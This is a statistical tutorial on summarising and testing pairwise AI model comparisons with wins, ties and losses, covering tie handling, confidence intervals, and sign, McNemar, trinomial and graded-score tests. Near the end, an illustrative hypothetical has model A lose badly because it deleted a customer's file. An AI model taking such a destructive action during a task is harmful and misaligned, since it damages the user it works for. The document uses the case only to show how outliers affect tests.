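An evaluator can reduce ties by adding a finer measure, but that measure may then determine the result. In EMPULSE, a trial of a heart failure drug that Pocock and colleagues discuss, 69.5% of pairs were still tied after the analysts compared deaths and heart failure events. They then compared scores on a symptom questionnaire, counting a gap of less than 5 points as a tie, and the share of tied pairs fell to about 6%. The questionnaire accounted for 8.8 of the 14.9 percentage points of the total win difference.

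Some evaluations make the judge pick a winner even when neither output seems better. If the judge had been forced to pick a winner on A's 10 tied tasks and had chosen at random, the record would on average have been 23 wins and 17 losses, or 57.5%, which is the half-credit rate. But a judge who sees no difference in quality may fall back on a habit, such as preferring the longer answer. A habit that always favoured A would make the record 28–12, or 70%, and one that always favoured B would make it 18–22, or 45%, putting B ahead. The raw win rate and the win-or-tie rate are therefore the lowest and highest scores A could have got if ties had not been allowed.

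Using answer length to break ties is risky. Landesberg used it to help recalibrate five judges' scores, which broke many ties and slightly improved the answers selected. But the judges' agreement with the reference labels about which of two answers was better fell by an average of 3.7 points.

### Whether ties show that two models are close

Most rating systems for AI models treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on three sets of arena votes, the largest with 106,000 votes on 55 models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. For each vote in order, they used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, then updated the ratings.

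They repeated the exercise without updating the ratings after draws. Predictions, which still had to cover draws, improved slightly on average for all four rating systems, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gained the most, and its accuracy on one of the three sets rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

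To find out what does predict a draw, Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score the prompts from 3,000 votes for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Across all 106,000 votes, the gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. The draw rate stayed about the same except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where draws were 4% to 11% less likely.

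Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, seems to find the opposite. Among pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, closely matched pairs tied more often. The median tie rate was 11.4% for all pairs but 21.1% for pairs whose decisive win rate was within 10 points of 50%. Across pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the decisive win rate's distance from 50% was −0.575.

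Part of the explanation is that the two studies use different units. Tang and colleagues ask whether a single vote will be a draw, which depends heavily on the prompt. Lee's data points are averages over hundreds of votes. If every pair of models faces a similar mix of easy and hard prompts, the effect of the prompts largely cancels out, and differences between the models are easier to see. Easy prompts can therefore cause many of the ties within each pair, while some pairs tie more often than others because their models are more closely matched.

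The samples also differ greatly. Lee had 34 pairs, of which only 6 had margins of 10 points or less. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.29 to −0.76 if the pairs were independent, but they are not fully independent if the same model appears in several of them. Most pairs were mismatches, with a median margin of 32 points, which means the stronger model won about 82% of decisive votes. Tang and colleagues also found fewer draws among the most mismatched models, so the two studies agree on the direction of the effect.

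The two studies still disagree on the size of the effect. Lee's close pairs tied nearly twice as often as the typical pair, a much larger difference than any in the rating-gap analysis. Some of the effect may not show up in ratings, because they summarise a model's results against all its opponents and can miss how it does against a particular one. The two studies may also count ties differently. Lee's median tie rate of 11.4% is far below the 29.4% that Guo and colleagues found in an early set of arena votes. Leaving out "both bad" votes would lower the rate, but Lee doesn't say whether they were left out.

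For a record of a few dozen tasks, the finding about prompts is more useful, because the evaluator's choice of tasks partly determines the tie rate. A's 10 ties with B could mean that the models are close or that 10 of the tasks were easy. An evaluator can often tell which by reading the tied outputs.

### The case for and against dropping ties

The main argument for dropping ties is that an evaluator can change the tie rate without changing the models. Suppose the evaluator adds 20 tasks so easy that A and B tie on all of them. The record becomes 18–30–12. The decisive win rate stays at 60%, but the half-credit rate falls from 57.5% to 55%, the net margin falls from 15 points to 10, and the win-or-tie rate rises from 70% to 80%.

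Lee drops ties for the related reason that a tie carries no information about which model is better. The sign test, a standard test of whether one model wins more often than another, also uses only decisive tasks. Recent benchmarks do the same. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 models on 400 image briefs, counts only decisive comparisons towards its main ranking, and keeps the ties for diagnostics.

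The main argument against dropping ties is that it makes differences look larger than users will find them. A model with 3 wins, 95 ties and 2 losses has the same decisive win rate as one with 60 wins and 40 losses, but switching to the first model would make almost no difference. Lee calls the analysis without ties a best case. In one of Lee's comparisons of the three methods, a tenth of model pairs had margins below 13.3 points with ties dropped. That cut-off fell to 10.5 points with half-credit, as a tie rate of 21% would produce, and to 9.3 when every tie counted against the same one of the two models. Lee's main analysis puts the cut-off with ties dropped at 8.2 points instead of 13.3, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values.

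Ties may also contain information that a better rating model could use. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* adds a separate term for ties to a rating model and reports a significantly better fit to arena votes. This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that ratings improve when draws no longer move them closer together, because such a model needn't treat a draw as half a win.

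Evidence from training is mixed. Guo and colleagues developed a training method that can learn from ties and tested how well the resulting model predicted preferences. Including ties raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5% on human votes from Chatbot Arena, but lowered it from 77.2% to 76.4% on UltraFeedback, where a tie means that GPT-4 gave two answers the same score. These small differences, each from a single test, fit the idea that a tie called by a person is more informative than one produced by a coarse scale, but support it only weakly.

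Dropping ties is reasonable if the evaluator only wants to know which model is better, but they should be kept if the evaluator also wants to know how much difference the choice will make, because ties are evidence that the difference is small.

### Reporting a record that contains ties

An evaluator should publish W, T and L, choose the main summary before seeing any verdicts, and show whether the conclusion holds under a different summary. Readers can use the three counts to calculate any figure in the first table. The report should also say whether the judge could call a tie and how many ties were double failures, since readers can't work out either from the counts.

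Evaluators need to choose the summary and the rules for deciding a win in advance, because they could otherwise pick whichever figure favours the preferred model. Pocock and colleagues describe DAPA-MI, a trial of a diabetes drug in heart attack patients. Its investigators replaced the original main outcome because too few patients were dying or being admitted with heart failure, and they did so without knowing which treatment the patients were on. The new measure compared patients on seven outcomes in order and gave a win ratio of 1.34, with a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.50. The original outcome showed no effect, and weight loss contributed by far the most to the new result.

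For the comparison of A and B, the net margin is a sensible main summary and the decisive win rate a sensible check. A is ahead on both, by 15 points and by 60% to 40%, so the evaluator can say that A won more often than B in this sample. The evaluator should not say that A beats B on most tasks, because this is true of the decisive tasks but not of all 40. Six of the seven summaries would not support ranking X above Y, so anyone who published that ranking would have to explain why readers should care only about outright wins.

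## Confidence intervals for a record that contains ties

Model A's net margin of 15 points and its half-credit win rate of 57.5% are both calculated from all 40 tasks. The Wilson interval for the 30 decisive tasks does not apply to either figure, because a new set of tasks could change the number of ties as well as the split between wins and losses.

### The standard error of the net margin

Score each task +1 if A wins, 0 if the models tie and −1 if A loses. The average score over the 40 tasks is the net margin, (18 − 12)/40 = 0.15. Let pW and pL be the true shares of wins and losses. In the long run the scores average pW − pL. The squared score is 1 for a win or a loss and 0 for a tie, so it averages pW + pL. The variance of a single score is the average square minus the square of the average, and averaging n independent tasks divides it by n:

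variance of the net margin = [pW + pL − (pW − pL)²]/n

For A, the variance is (0.75 − 0.0225)/40 = 0.0182. Its square root is 0.135, so the standard error is 13.5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from −11.4 to +41.4 points.

Half-credit scoring gives each task 1, ½ or 0, which is the first score plus one, divided by two. Halving a score halves its standard error, so A's half-credit rate has a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from 44.3% to 70.7%. The two intervals carry the same information, since a net margin of zero corresponds to a half-credit rate of 50%. Both include values at which B is the better model.

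*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) gives the same formula for paired pass/fail data, where a win is a task that only A passes, a loss is one that only B passes, and a tie is one that both pass or both fail. Methods for paired pass/fail data therefore often, but not always, apply to a judge's verdicts.

### How ties change the width

For a given net margin, more ties mean a narrower interval. Each record in the table has 40 tasks and a net margin of 15 points.

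| Record (W–T–L) | Tie rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–0–17 | 0% | 15.6 | −15.6 to +45.6 |
| 18–10–12 | 25% | 13.5 | −11.4 to +41.4 |
| 13–20–7 | 50% | 10.9 | −6.4 to +36.4 |
| 8–30–2 | 75% | 7.5 | +0.2 to +29.8 |

A tie scores 0, close to the average of 0.15, while a win scores far above it and a loss far below. Six more wins than losses is also stronger evidence of a difference between the models when it comes from 10 decisive tasks than from 40.

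Adding easy tasks that end in ties narrows the interval but does not strengthen the evidence. The 20 easy ties in the previous section cut A's margin to 10 points and narrow its interval to between −7.7 and +27.7 points, but the margin is 1.11 standard errors above zero with or without them.

In pass/fail benchmarks, ties are the reason for comparing models task by task. Suppose the 8–30–2 record came from tests in which A passed 26 tasks and B passed 20, including 18 that both passed. An analyst with only the two totals would have to treat them as separate samples, which gives a standard error of 10.9 points for the difference in pass rates, compared with 7.5 for the paired analysis. Bowyer and colleagues explain that the effects of individual questions partly cancel when both models answer the same questions and their results are positively correlated.

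### Mistakes with the win and loss shares

Treating A's win share and loss share as if they came from separate samples also gives the wrong standard error for the gap between them. The variance of the 45% win share is 0.45 × 0.55/40 and that of the 30% loss share is 0.30 × 0.70/40. Adding the two and taking the square root gives 10.7 points, but the correct figure is 13.5. A cannot lose a task it wins, so luck that raises one share tends to lower the other, and the gap varies more than it would if the shares were independent. The sum of the two variances leaves out the term 2pWpL/n, which accounts for this.

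Using the wrong formula can make a doubtful lead look clear. For a record of 20 wins, 10 losses and 10 ties, the wrong formula gives an interval for the margin of +4.5 to +45.5 points, while the right one gives −0.7 to +50.7. If two models are equally good and tie on a quarter of tasks, the wrong formula's 95% interval contains the true margin only about 88% of the time on large task sets.

Checking whether separate intervals for the two shares overlap usually errs in the other direction. For a record of 15–20–5, the Wilson intervals are 24% to 53% for the win share and 5% to 26% for the loss share. They overlap, but this does not show that the models are level, because the net margin of 25 points has an interval of +4.5 to +45.5, which excludes zero. With simple Wald intervals, the overlap check is always at least as strict as checking whether the net margin's interval excludes zero, and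 the two match only when there are no ties.

A subtler error is to take a good interval for the decisive win rate and convert it to a net margin by multiplying by the observed share of decisive tasks. This treats the tie rate as known. If A won 6 tasks, tied 34 and lost none, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the decisive win rate would run from 54% to 100%, which converts to a net margin of +1.2 to +15.0 points. The upper end equals the observed margin, which wrongly implies that the true margin cannot be higher. Newcombe found that intervals built this way contained the true difference only 78% of the time on average, even though the interval they started from is very cautious.

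### Why a binomial interval does not fit a half-credit rate

The binomial formula for the standard error of a percentage gives too large a value for a half-credit rate whenever there are ties. For A, it gives √(0.575 × 0.425/40), or 7.8 points, instead of 6.7. The formula assumes that every task scores 1 or 0, so it includes the noise that would come from settling each tie by a coin flip. If h is the half-credit rate and t is the tie rate, the true variance of one score is h(1 − h) − t/4, while the binomial formula uses h(1 − h).

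The Wilson formula gives an interval of 42.2% to 71.5% for A, which is still too wide. Exact binomial methods may not work at all, because they need a whole number of wins and a record of 18–11–11 counts as 23.5 wins.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared chat assistants on 1,024 conversations, where an assistant won a conversation if it satisfied more items on a checklist. The paper reports a "tie-accounted" win rate of 55.4% ± 2.7 points. The binomial formula would give a margin of 3.0 points, and dropping the ties would give a larger one. The published margin is consistent with counting each tie as half a win, if roughly a fifth of the conversations were tied.

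### Intervals for small records

The net margin interval used so far, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a win rate. If A and B tie on all 40 tasks, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though 40 ties don't prove that the models are identical.

Newcombe calculated the coverage of this simple interval for 9,100 combinations of sample size and true rates, with between 10 and 100 pairs. Coverage averaged 85.4% and was close to zero in the worst case. *Interval Estimation for the Difference between Correlated Proportions* (Romano, Kim and colleagues, 2013) reported higher coverage. In simulations of 100,000 samples for each of 405 conditions, coverage averaged 89% with 10 pairs, 94% with 50 and 95% with 100.

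Different tie rates probably explain most of this disagreement. Half of Newcombe's combinations had true tie rates above about 81%, and samples with no decisive pairs, which produce the zero-width interval, came up 9.5% of the time. In Romano and colleagues' example condition, 47% of pairs tie. For a record like A's, with 40 tasks and a quarter of them tied, the simple interval is probably only a little too narrow, but it is much less reliable when most tasks are ties.

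Several better methods exist, but not all suit a judge's verdicts. Newcombe's simpler recommendation combines the Wilson intervals for the two models' pass rates. It requires knowing in how many ties both models passed and in how many both failed, which a judge who records only "tie" does not provide. Newcombe also considers people choosing between two alternatives when some have no preference, and concludes that his simpler methods need an extra assumption there. His more elaborate methods work, but they need special software.

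Two other intervals use only W, L and n. The easier one, from *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions* (Bonett and Price, 2012), is calculated by adding one win and one loss to the record and then using the simple formula. A's record becomes 19 wins and 13 losses in 42 tasks, which gives a margin of 14.3 points, a standard error of 13.3 and an interval from −11.8 to +40.3.

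The other is a score interval that Toshiro Tango published in 1998. It applies Wilson's idea to paired data by giving every candidate margin d its own standard error. A candidate stays in the interval if

|W − L − nd| ≤ 1.96 × √(n(2q + d(1 − d)))

where q is the loss rate that fits the record best if the true margin is d. The formula for q, as *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets it out, is (√(B² − 4AC) − B)/2A, with A = 2n, B = −W − L + (2n − W + L)d and C = −Ld(1 − d). For A's record, a candidate margin of 39.5 points gives q = 19.4% and a standard error of 12.5 points. The observed 15 points is 1.96 of those standard errors below 39.5, so 39.5 is the upper end. A computer finds both ends by trial and error.

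The table compares these with the simple interval and with a Bayesian one. All figures are net margins in points.

| Method | 18–10–12 | 8–30–2 | 0–40–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −11.4 to +41.4 | +0.2 to +29.8 | 0 to 0 |
| Bonett and Price | −11.8 to +40.3 | −1.3 to +29.9 | −6.6 to +6.6 |
| Tango | −11.8 to +39.5 | −0.6 to +31.1 | −8.8 to +8.8 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | −11.6 to +38.5 | −1.0 to +29.3 | −6.9 to +6.9 |

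The choice of interval hardly matters for A's record. For 8–30–2, only the simple interval excludes zero, and it does so by 0.2 percentage points. An evaluator should not announce a winner based on that margin.

Romano and colleagues prefer the Bonett and Price interval, whose coverage averaged 97% with 10 pairs and 95% with 50 or more. Coverage for Tango's interval averaged 95% to 96%, but it varied more across conditions and was often too high when the true margin was large. Romano and colleagues did not test samples of 20, 30 or 40, and they recommend that someone do so. The Bonett and Price interval is a sensible default because it did well at 10 pairs and at 50 or more, and it is quick to compute on a calculator. The advantage of Tango's interval is that it matches a standard test for paired data. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* points out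 that both rest on the same score function, so they cannot contradict each other.

### The probability that A is better

The Bayesian row in the table comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution from two outcomes to three. A flat prior treats every combination of win, tie and loss rates as equally likely before the comparison, and it leads to a Dirichlet distribution whose three parameters are the counts plus one, here 19, 11 and 13. To get an interval, an analyst draws several thousand sets of three rates from this distribution, subtracts the loss rate from the win rate in each, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Bowyer and colleagues do the same with four outcomes to put intervals on accuracy measures that are not simple averages. Drawing the three rates together accounts for the link between wins and losses, which is lost when they are mistakenly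 treated as independent.

A's win rate exceeds its loss rate in about 86% of the posterior samples, so the probability that A is better is about 86%. The earlier analysis of the 30 decisive tasks alone gave the same figure because, under the flat prior, the split between wins and losses follows a Beta distribution with parameters W + 1 and L + 1 however many ties there are. Ties affect the likely size of A's lead, but not the probability that A is ahead.

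A is 86% likely to be the better model, even though the 95% interval for its lead runs from −11.6 to +38.5 and so includes zero. An interval of this kind leaves 2.5% of the probability outside each end, so it excludes zero only when one model is more than 97.5% likely to be better. B still has about a one in seven chance of being the better model. Someone choosing between two equally priced models could reasonably pick A on that evidence, but someone publishing a ranking would want more. The 86% also includes very small leads. The probability that A leads by more than 5 points is about 76%.

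The probability that A is better also depends on the prior. An evaluator who expects two leading models to be close might use a Beta(10, 10) prior, which gives a 95% probability that the decisive win rate is between about 29% and 71%. With this prior, the probability that A is better falls to about 80%.

### How Bayesian intervals did in simulated paired comparisons

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated coverage for the difference between two models that answer the same questions, with a usually positive correlation between the models. On small question sets, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried, including the simple paired interval and the bootstrap, fell well short of their stated coverage. Their Bayesian method, which estimated the two pass rates and the correlation together, did much better. A simpler Bayesian version that ignored the pairing was a reasonable substitute, though its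 intervals can be wider than necessary.

As in the single-model test, the simulation favours the Bayesian method because the simulated rates match its prior. Two models with pass rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100% also differ by 33 points on average, far more than two leading models usually do. Bowyer and colleagues ran extra checks in which they drew the true rates from other distributions or fixed them, and these are more informative for closely matched models. In these checks, the Bayesian interval's coverage still approached the stated level at least as fast as the simple paired interval's. But the two methods had very similar coverage when the models had exactly the same pass rate, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the gap between the models grew.

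For two closely matched models, these results are not a strong reason to prefer a Bayesian interval to a simple one. They also aren't a direct test of the three-outcome Dirichlet analysis. The method tested needs separate counts of double passes and double failures, which a judge's record usually lacks. The better reasons to use a Dirichlet analysis are that it copes with records that are all or nearly all ties and gives a probability that A is better.

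### Error bars on all three percentages

Some readers want a chart of the win, tie and loss percentages with an error bar on each. Three separate 95% intervals would together contain all three true rates less than 95% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error among the three, so each interval has a confidence level of 98.3% and uses 2.39 standard errors in place of 1.96. With Wilson's formula, A's bars are:

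| Outcome | Share | Separate 95% interval | Simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 45% | 31% to 60% | 28% to 63% |
| Tie | 25% | 14% to 40% | 12% to 44% |
| Loss | 30% | 18% to 45% | 16% to 49% |

These bars describe each share separately. A chart that shows them should print the net margin and its interval next to them, because many readers will otherwise compare the win and loss bars by eye and make the overlap mistake.

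## Paired tests of whether one model is better

A and B did the same 40 tasks, so the suitable tests of A's lead are paired tests, which compare the two models' results on each task.

### The sign test

The sign test drops ties and treats each decisive task as a coin flip. If A and B are equally likely to win a decisive task, the probability that A wins exactly k of the 30 is C(30, k)/2³⁰. Adding up the values for k = 18 to 30 gives 18.1%. B would finish 18–12 or better just as often, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.36. Two equally good models would therefore produce a lead at least this large in more than a third of comparisons with 30 decisive tasks.

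The one-sided p-value of 0.18 is valid only if the evaluator decided, before seeing any verdicts, not to treat a lead for B as evidence that B is better. Otherwise, the correct value is the two-sided 0.36.

The table gives the smallest winning score with a two-sided p-value under 0.05, and the next score down, which misses.

| Decisive tasks | Smallest score that passes | p | Next score down | p |
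|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | 5–0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 5–1 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.008 | 7–1 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 9–1 | 0.021 | 8–2 | 0.109 |
| 15 | 12–3 | 0.035 | 11–4 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | 14–6 | 0.115 |
| 25 | 18–7 | 0.043 | 17–8 | 0.108 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 0.043 | 20–10 | 0.099 |
| 35 | 24–11 | 0.041 | 23–12 | 0.090 |
| 40 | 27–13 | 0.038 | 26–14 | 0.081 |
| 45 | 30–15 | 0.036 | 29–16 | 0.072 |
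| 50 | 33–17 | 0.033 | 32–18 | 0.065 |

For other counts, a quick rule is that the lead (wins minus losses) must be at least 2√n + 1, where n is the number of decisive tasks. The rule gives the right threshold for every n from 5 to 50 except 17, 37 and 44, where a lead two tasks smaller is enough. With 30 decisive tasks, the lead must be at least 12, and A's lead is 6.

Only decisive tasks count towards n. If A and B tie on 34 of 40 tasks, A has to win all six of the others to reach 0.05. With 35 ties, no result can reach it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) also uses the number of items on which two systems differ as the sample size of a paired comparison. *PriorProof* (2026), which tests ways of judging how novel a proof's technique is, compared its own method with a language model on 76 pairs of proofs. The language model alone was right on 15 pairs and PriorProof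 alone on 8 (p = 0.21). With 23 decisive pairs, the language model needed a 17–6 result to reach 0.05.

Real evaluations also produce 5–0 splits. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a language model with human judges on deliberately damaged recordings, in 48 small groups of clips. Seven groups were significant under intervals that treated the two judges as separate samples, but only two, both with 8–0 splits, were significant under the exact paired test. In three of the other five, every disagreement went the same way, but there were too few disagreements to reach significance. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authority, sensibly publishes the smallest significant split for each plausible number of decisive scenarios among its 45.

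### McNemar's test for pass/fail tasks

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, applies to pass/fail tasks and uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. Its exact version is the sign test on those tasks.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models 20 steel-beam problems in which the load was more than the beam could carry, so the right response was to decline. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 15 under the ordinary prompt and 18 under a prompt that gave one point for a right answer and took away nine for a wrong one. This compares two prompts for one model, but the arithmetic of a paired test would be the same for two models.

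| | Declined under the penalty prompt | Did not decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined under the ordinary prompt | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Did not decline | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The prompts led to different results on five beams, four in one direction and one in the other. Five flips of a fair coin split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, in 12 of 32 cases, so the p-value is 0.38. The apparently large rise from 75% to 90% depends on only these five beams. In another of their experiments, Claude Opus 5 went from 0 of 20 to 5 of 20 when the problem text stated its assumptions more clearly, and even that change had a p-value of 0.0625.

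*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example in which one method solves 15 of 20 problems and another solves 8. Seven problems are solved by both, so the first method alone solves eight and the second alone solves one. McNemar's test on that 8–1 split gives a p-value of 0.039. An analyst with only the two totals would have to use an unpaired test, and Fisher's exact test, a standard one, gives 0.054.

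The power an unpaired test loses depends on the correlation ρ between the two models' results. If both models pass a share p of tasks, the variance of the difference on one task is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). An unpaired test leaves out the factor (1 − ρ), so it overstates the variance and needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many tasks. Pairing gains nothing when the results are uncorrelated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured this ratio on 40 comparisons between small open models, ten on each of four benchmarks. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, and the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 5.4.

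*Instability Floors* (2026), which examines fairness audits of medical AI agents, points out that a paired test can miss opposite effects that cancel across cases. If A were much better at spreadsheets and B much better at letters, a task set with equal numbers of each could end 15–15 with a p-value of 1.

### The mid-p correction

The exact test is cautious because wins come in whole numbers. With 30 decisive tasks, a 21–9 score or better happens by chance 4.3% of the time and 20–10 or better 9.9% of the time, so no cut-off gives a false positive rate of exactly 5%. The mid-p correction reduces this caution by counting only half the probability of the observed score in each tail:

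mid-p = exact two-sided p − probability of the observed score

For A, the probability of exactly 18 wins in 30 is 0.081, so the mid-p value is 0.362 − 0.081 = 0.28. Half of this, 0.14, is exactly the probability that B is the better model in the earlier Bayesian analysis with a flat prior. This equality holds for any record, so a reader who finds the Bayesian figure easier to understand can get it by halving the mid-p value.

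Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0% overall and 0.9% for samples of 10 to 30 pairs. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The textbook large-sample version, which compares (W − L)/√(W + L) with a normal distribution, averaged 4.3%. It exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never exceeded 5.4%. The averages are low partly because many combinations had true rates near 0 or 100%, where nearly every pair is a tie.

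Fagerland and colleagues advise researchers not to report the exact test. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children, a complication appeared in seven after a transplant and disappeared in one. That 7–1 split has an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, also says that researchers often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples. Most AI papers still seem to use the exact version, as Yang and Wang do.

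The mid-p test can exceed a 5% false positive rate for a particular number of decisive tasks. It gives 0.031 for a 5–0 score, which would count as significant, but two equal models with five decisive tasks produce a 5–0 score, in either direction, 6.25% of the time. The test stays under 5% in Fagerland and colleagues' results because the number of decisive tasks also varies by chance, and the false positive rate averages out across those numbers. An evaluator who needs the 5% limit to hold for the number of decisive tasks actually observed should use the exact test. For most small comparisons, mid-p is the better default, provided that the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results.

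The choice of test can matter on large samples too. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 from the large-sample test and 0.054 from the exact test. A p-value just under 0.05 from only one of two reasonable tests is not enough to call a model better.

### Four ways to test a record that contains ties

Statisticians have argued since at least the 1940s about how tests should handle ties. The main options all test the null hypothesis that A's true win share equals its true loss share, but they compare the record with different chance distributions.

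- **Dropping ties.** The sign test compares 18 wins with 30 fair coin flips.
- **Splitting them evenly.** Each model gets half the ties, so A has 23 wins out of 40, and the evaluator compares this with 40 coin flips.
- **Splitting them at random.** A coin flip settles each tie, and the evaluator applies the sign test to all 40 tasks.
- **Using the tie rate.** The trinomial test compares the lead, W − L, with the leads that chance would produce if 25% of tasks were ties and the rest were fair coin flips.

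The table shows how the tests perform with 40 tasks and a true tie rate of 25%. Size is how often a test finds a difference between two equal models at the 5% level. Power is the chance of detecting the difference when A's true shares are 50% wins and 25% losses. Both are rounded.

| Method | Size | Power | p for 18–10–12 | p for 21–10–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop ties, exact | 3.0% | 37% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
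| Drop ties, mid-p | 4.4% | 43% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Split evenly | 1.3% | 26% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Split at random | 3.8% | 32% | depends on the flips | depends on the flips |
| Trinomial | 3.8% | 41% | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Splitting ties evenly is the worst of these because, like the binomial interval for a half-credit rate, it overestimates the noise. Splitting them at random has a suitable false-positive rate but adds noise. The 21–10–9 record passes the sign test, but after a random split A needs at least 6 of the 10 ties to reach 27–13 and pass again, which happens only 38% of the time. Two evaluators with identical verdicts could therefore publish opposite conclusions.

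The argument for the trinomial test is more interesting. Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, argue that the sign test wastes the information in ties. Their test estimates the tie rate t as T/n. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a lead of d tasks is then a sum over k, the number of losses:

P(d) = Σ n!/((d + k)! k! (n − d − 2k)!) × ((1 − t)/2)^(d + 2k) × t^(n − d − 2k)

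The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(d) for the observed lead and every larger one, and the two-sided p-value is twice that. Real Statistics' *Trinomial Test*, a page for a spreadsheet add-in, gives an example with 7 wins, 2 ties and 1 loss, a lead of 6. The two-sided p-value is 0.049, compared with 0.070 for the sign test.

Bian and colleagues simulated 100,000 samples of 10 pairs each and ran the trinomial test and the sign test on them, both one-sided at the 5% level. When the true shares were 40% wins, 50% ties and 10% losses, the trinomial test detected the difference 31% of the time and the sign test 19%. When wins and losses each had a true share of 25%, the trinomial test gave a false positive 3.3% of the time and the sign test 1.3%, both below the permitted 5%.

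Most of this gain seems to come from correcting for the sign test being too conservative, which mid-p also does while ignoring ties. For 10 tasks, Bian and colleagues list two records (wins–ties–losses) that are significant only under the trinomial test, 6–3–1 and 4–6–0. A one-sided mid-p sign test also finds both significant, along with every other record on their list and 8–0–2, but its false positive rate is 5.5% when there are no ties.

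In large samples, the trinomial test does not have the substantial advantage over McNemar's test that they claim. Once t is estimated as T/n, the variance of the lead under the null hypothesis is n − T, which equals W + L. The large-sample trinomial statistic is therefore (W − L)/√(W + L), the same as McNemar's. Their proof covers only cases in which both tests would miss the difference more than half the time.

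The cause of the ties may matter more than the choice between these two tests. Bian and colleagues cite the statistician Knut Wittkowski's argument that ties carry no useful information when they are a real feature of what is being measured, but may deserve inclusion when they come from rounding. A judge's coarse scale produces ties by rounding, but no test can recover a difference that the judge did not record.

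For a comparison like A's, dropping ties and using mid-p is simple and has about as much power as anything else.

### Tests for graded scores

If a grader scores each output out of 100, tests can use the size of each win, which can make them much more sensitive. Suppose A's score minus B's on ten tasks is +15, +12, +10, +9, +7, +6, +4, −3, −2 and −1. A wins 7–3, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.34.

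The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The differences average 5.7 points and have a standard deviation of 6.1, which divided by √10 gives a standard error of 1.94. The ratio is 2.93, which has a p-value of 0.017 for ten tasks. The test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with ten tasks.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to 10 for the largest. A's three losses are the three smallest differences, so their ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign pluses and minuses to ten ranks, and in 14 of them the ranks with minuses add up to 6 or less. Doubling this to include the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 28/1,024, or 0.027. The test assumes that, if the models are equal, the differences are spread symmetrically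 around zero.

A permutation test uses the scores themselves and does not assume a normal distribution. If the two models are interchangeable, swapped scores on any task would have been just as likely, and swapping them reverses the sign of the difference. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of signs, 24 give an average difference at least 5.7 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.023.

Now suppose that A's 1-point loss had been a 40-point loss because it deleted the customer's file.

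| Test | Original scores | One loss of 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| Permutation test on the average | 0.023 | 0.81 |
| Paired t-test | 0.017 | 0.73 |

The sign test gives the same result for both sets because A wins 7–3 in each. A's average lead is now only 1.8 points, so the t-test and the permutation test give little evidence of a difference. The Wilcoxon test falls in between because it counts the disaster only as the largest rank. Testing the average is appropriate when total quality or rare disasters matter, and testing the wins is appropriate when the question is how often A is better.

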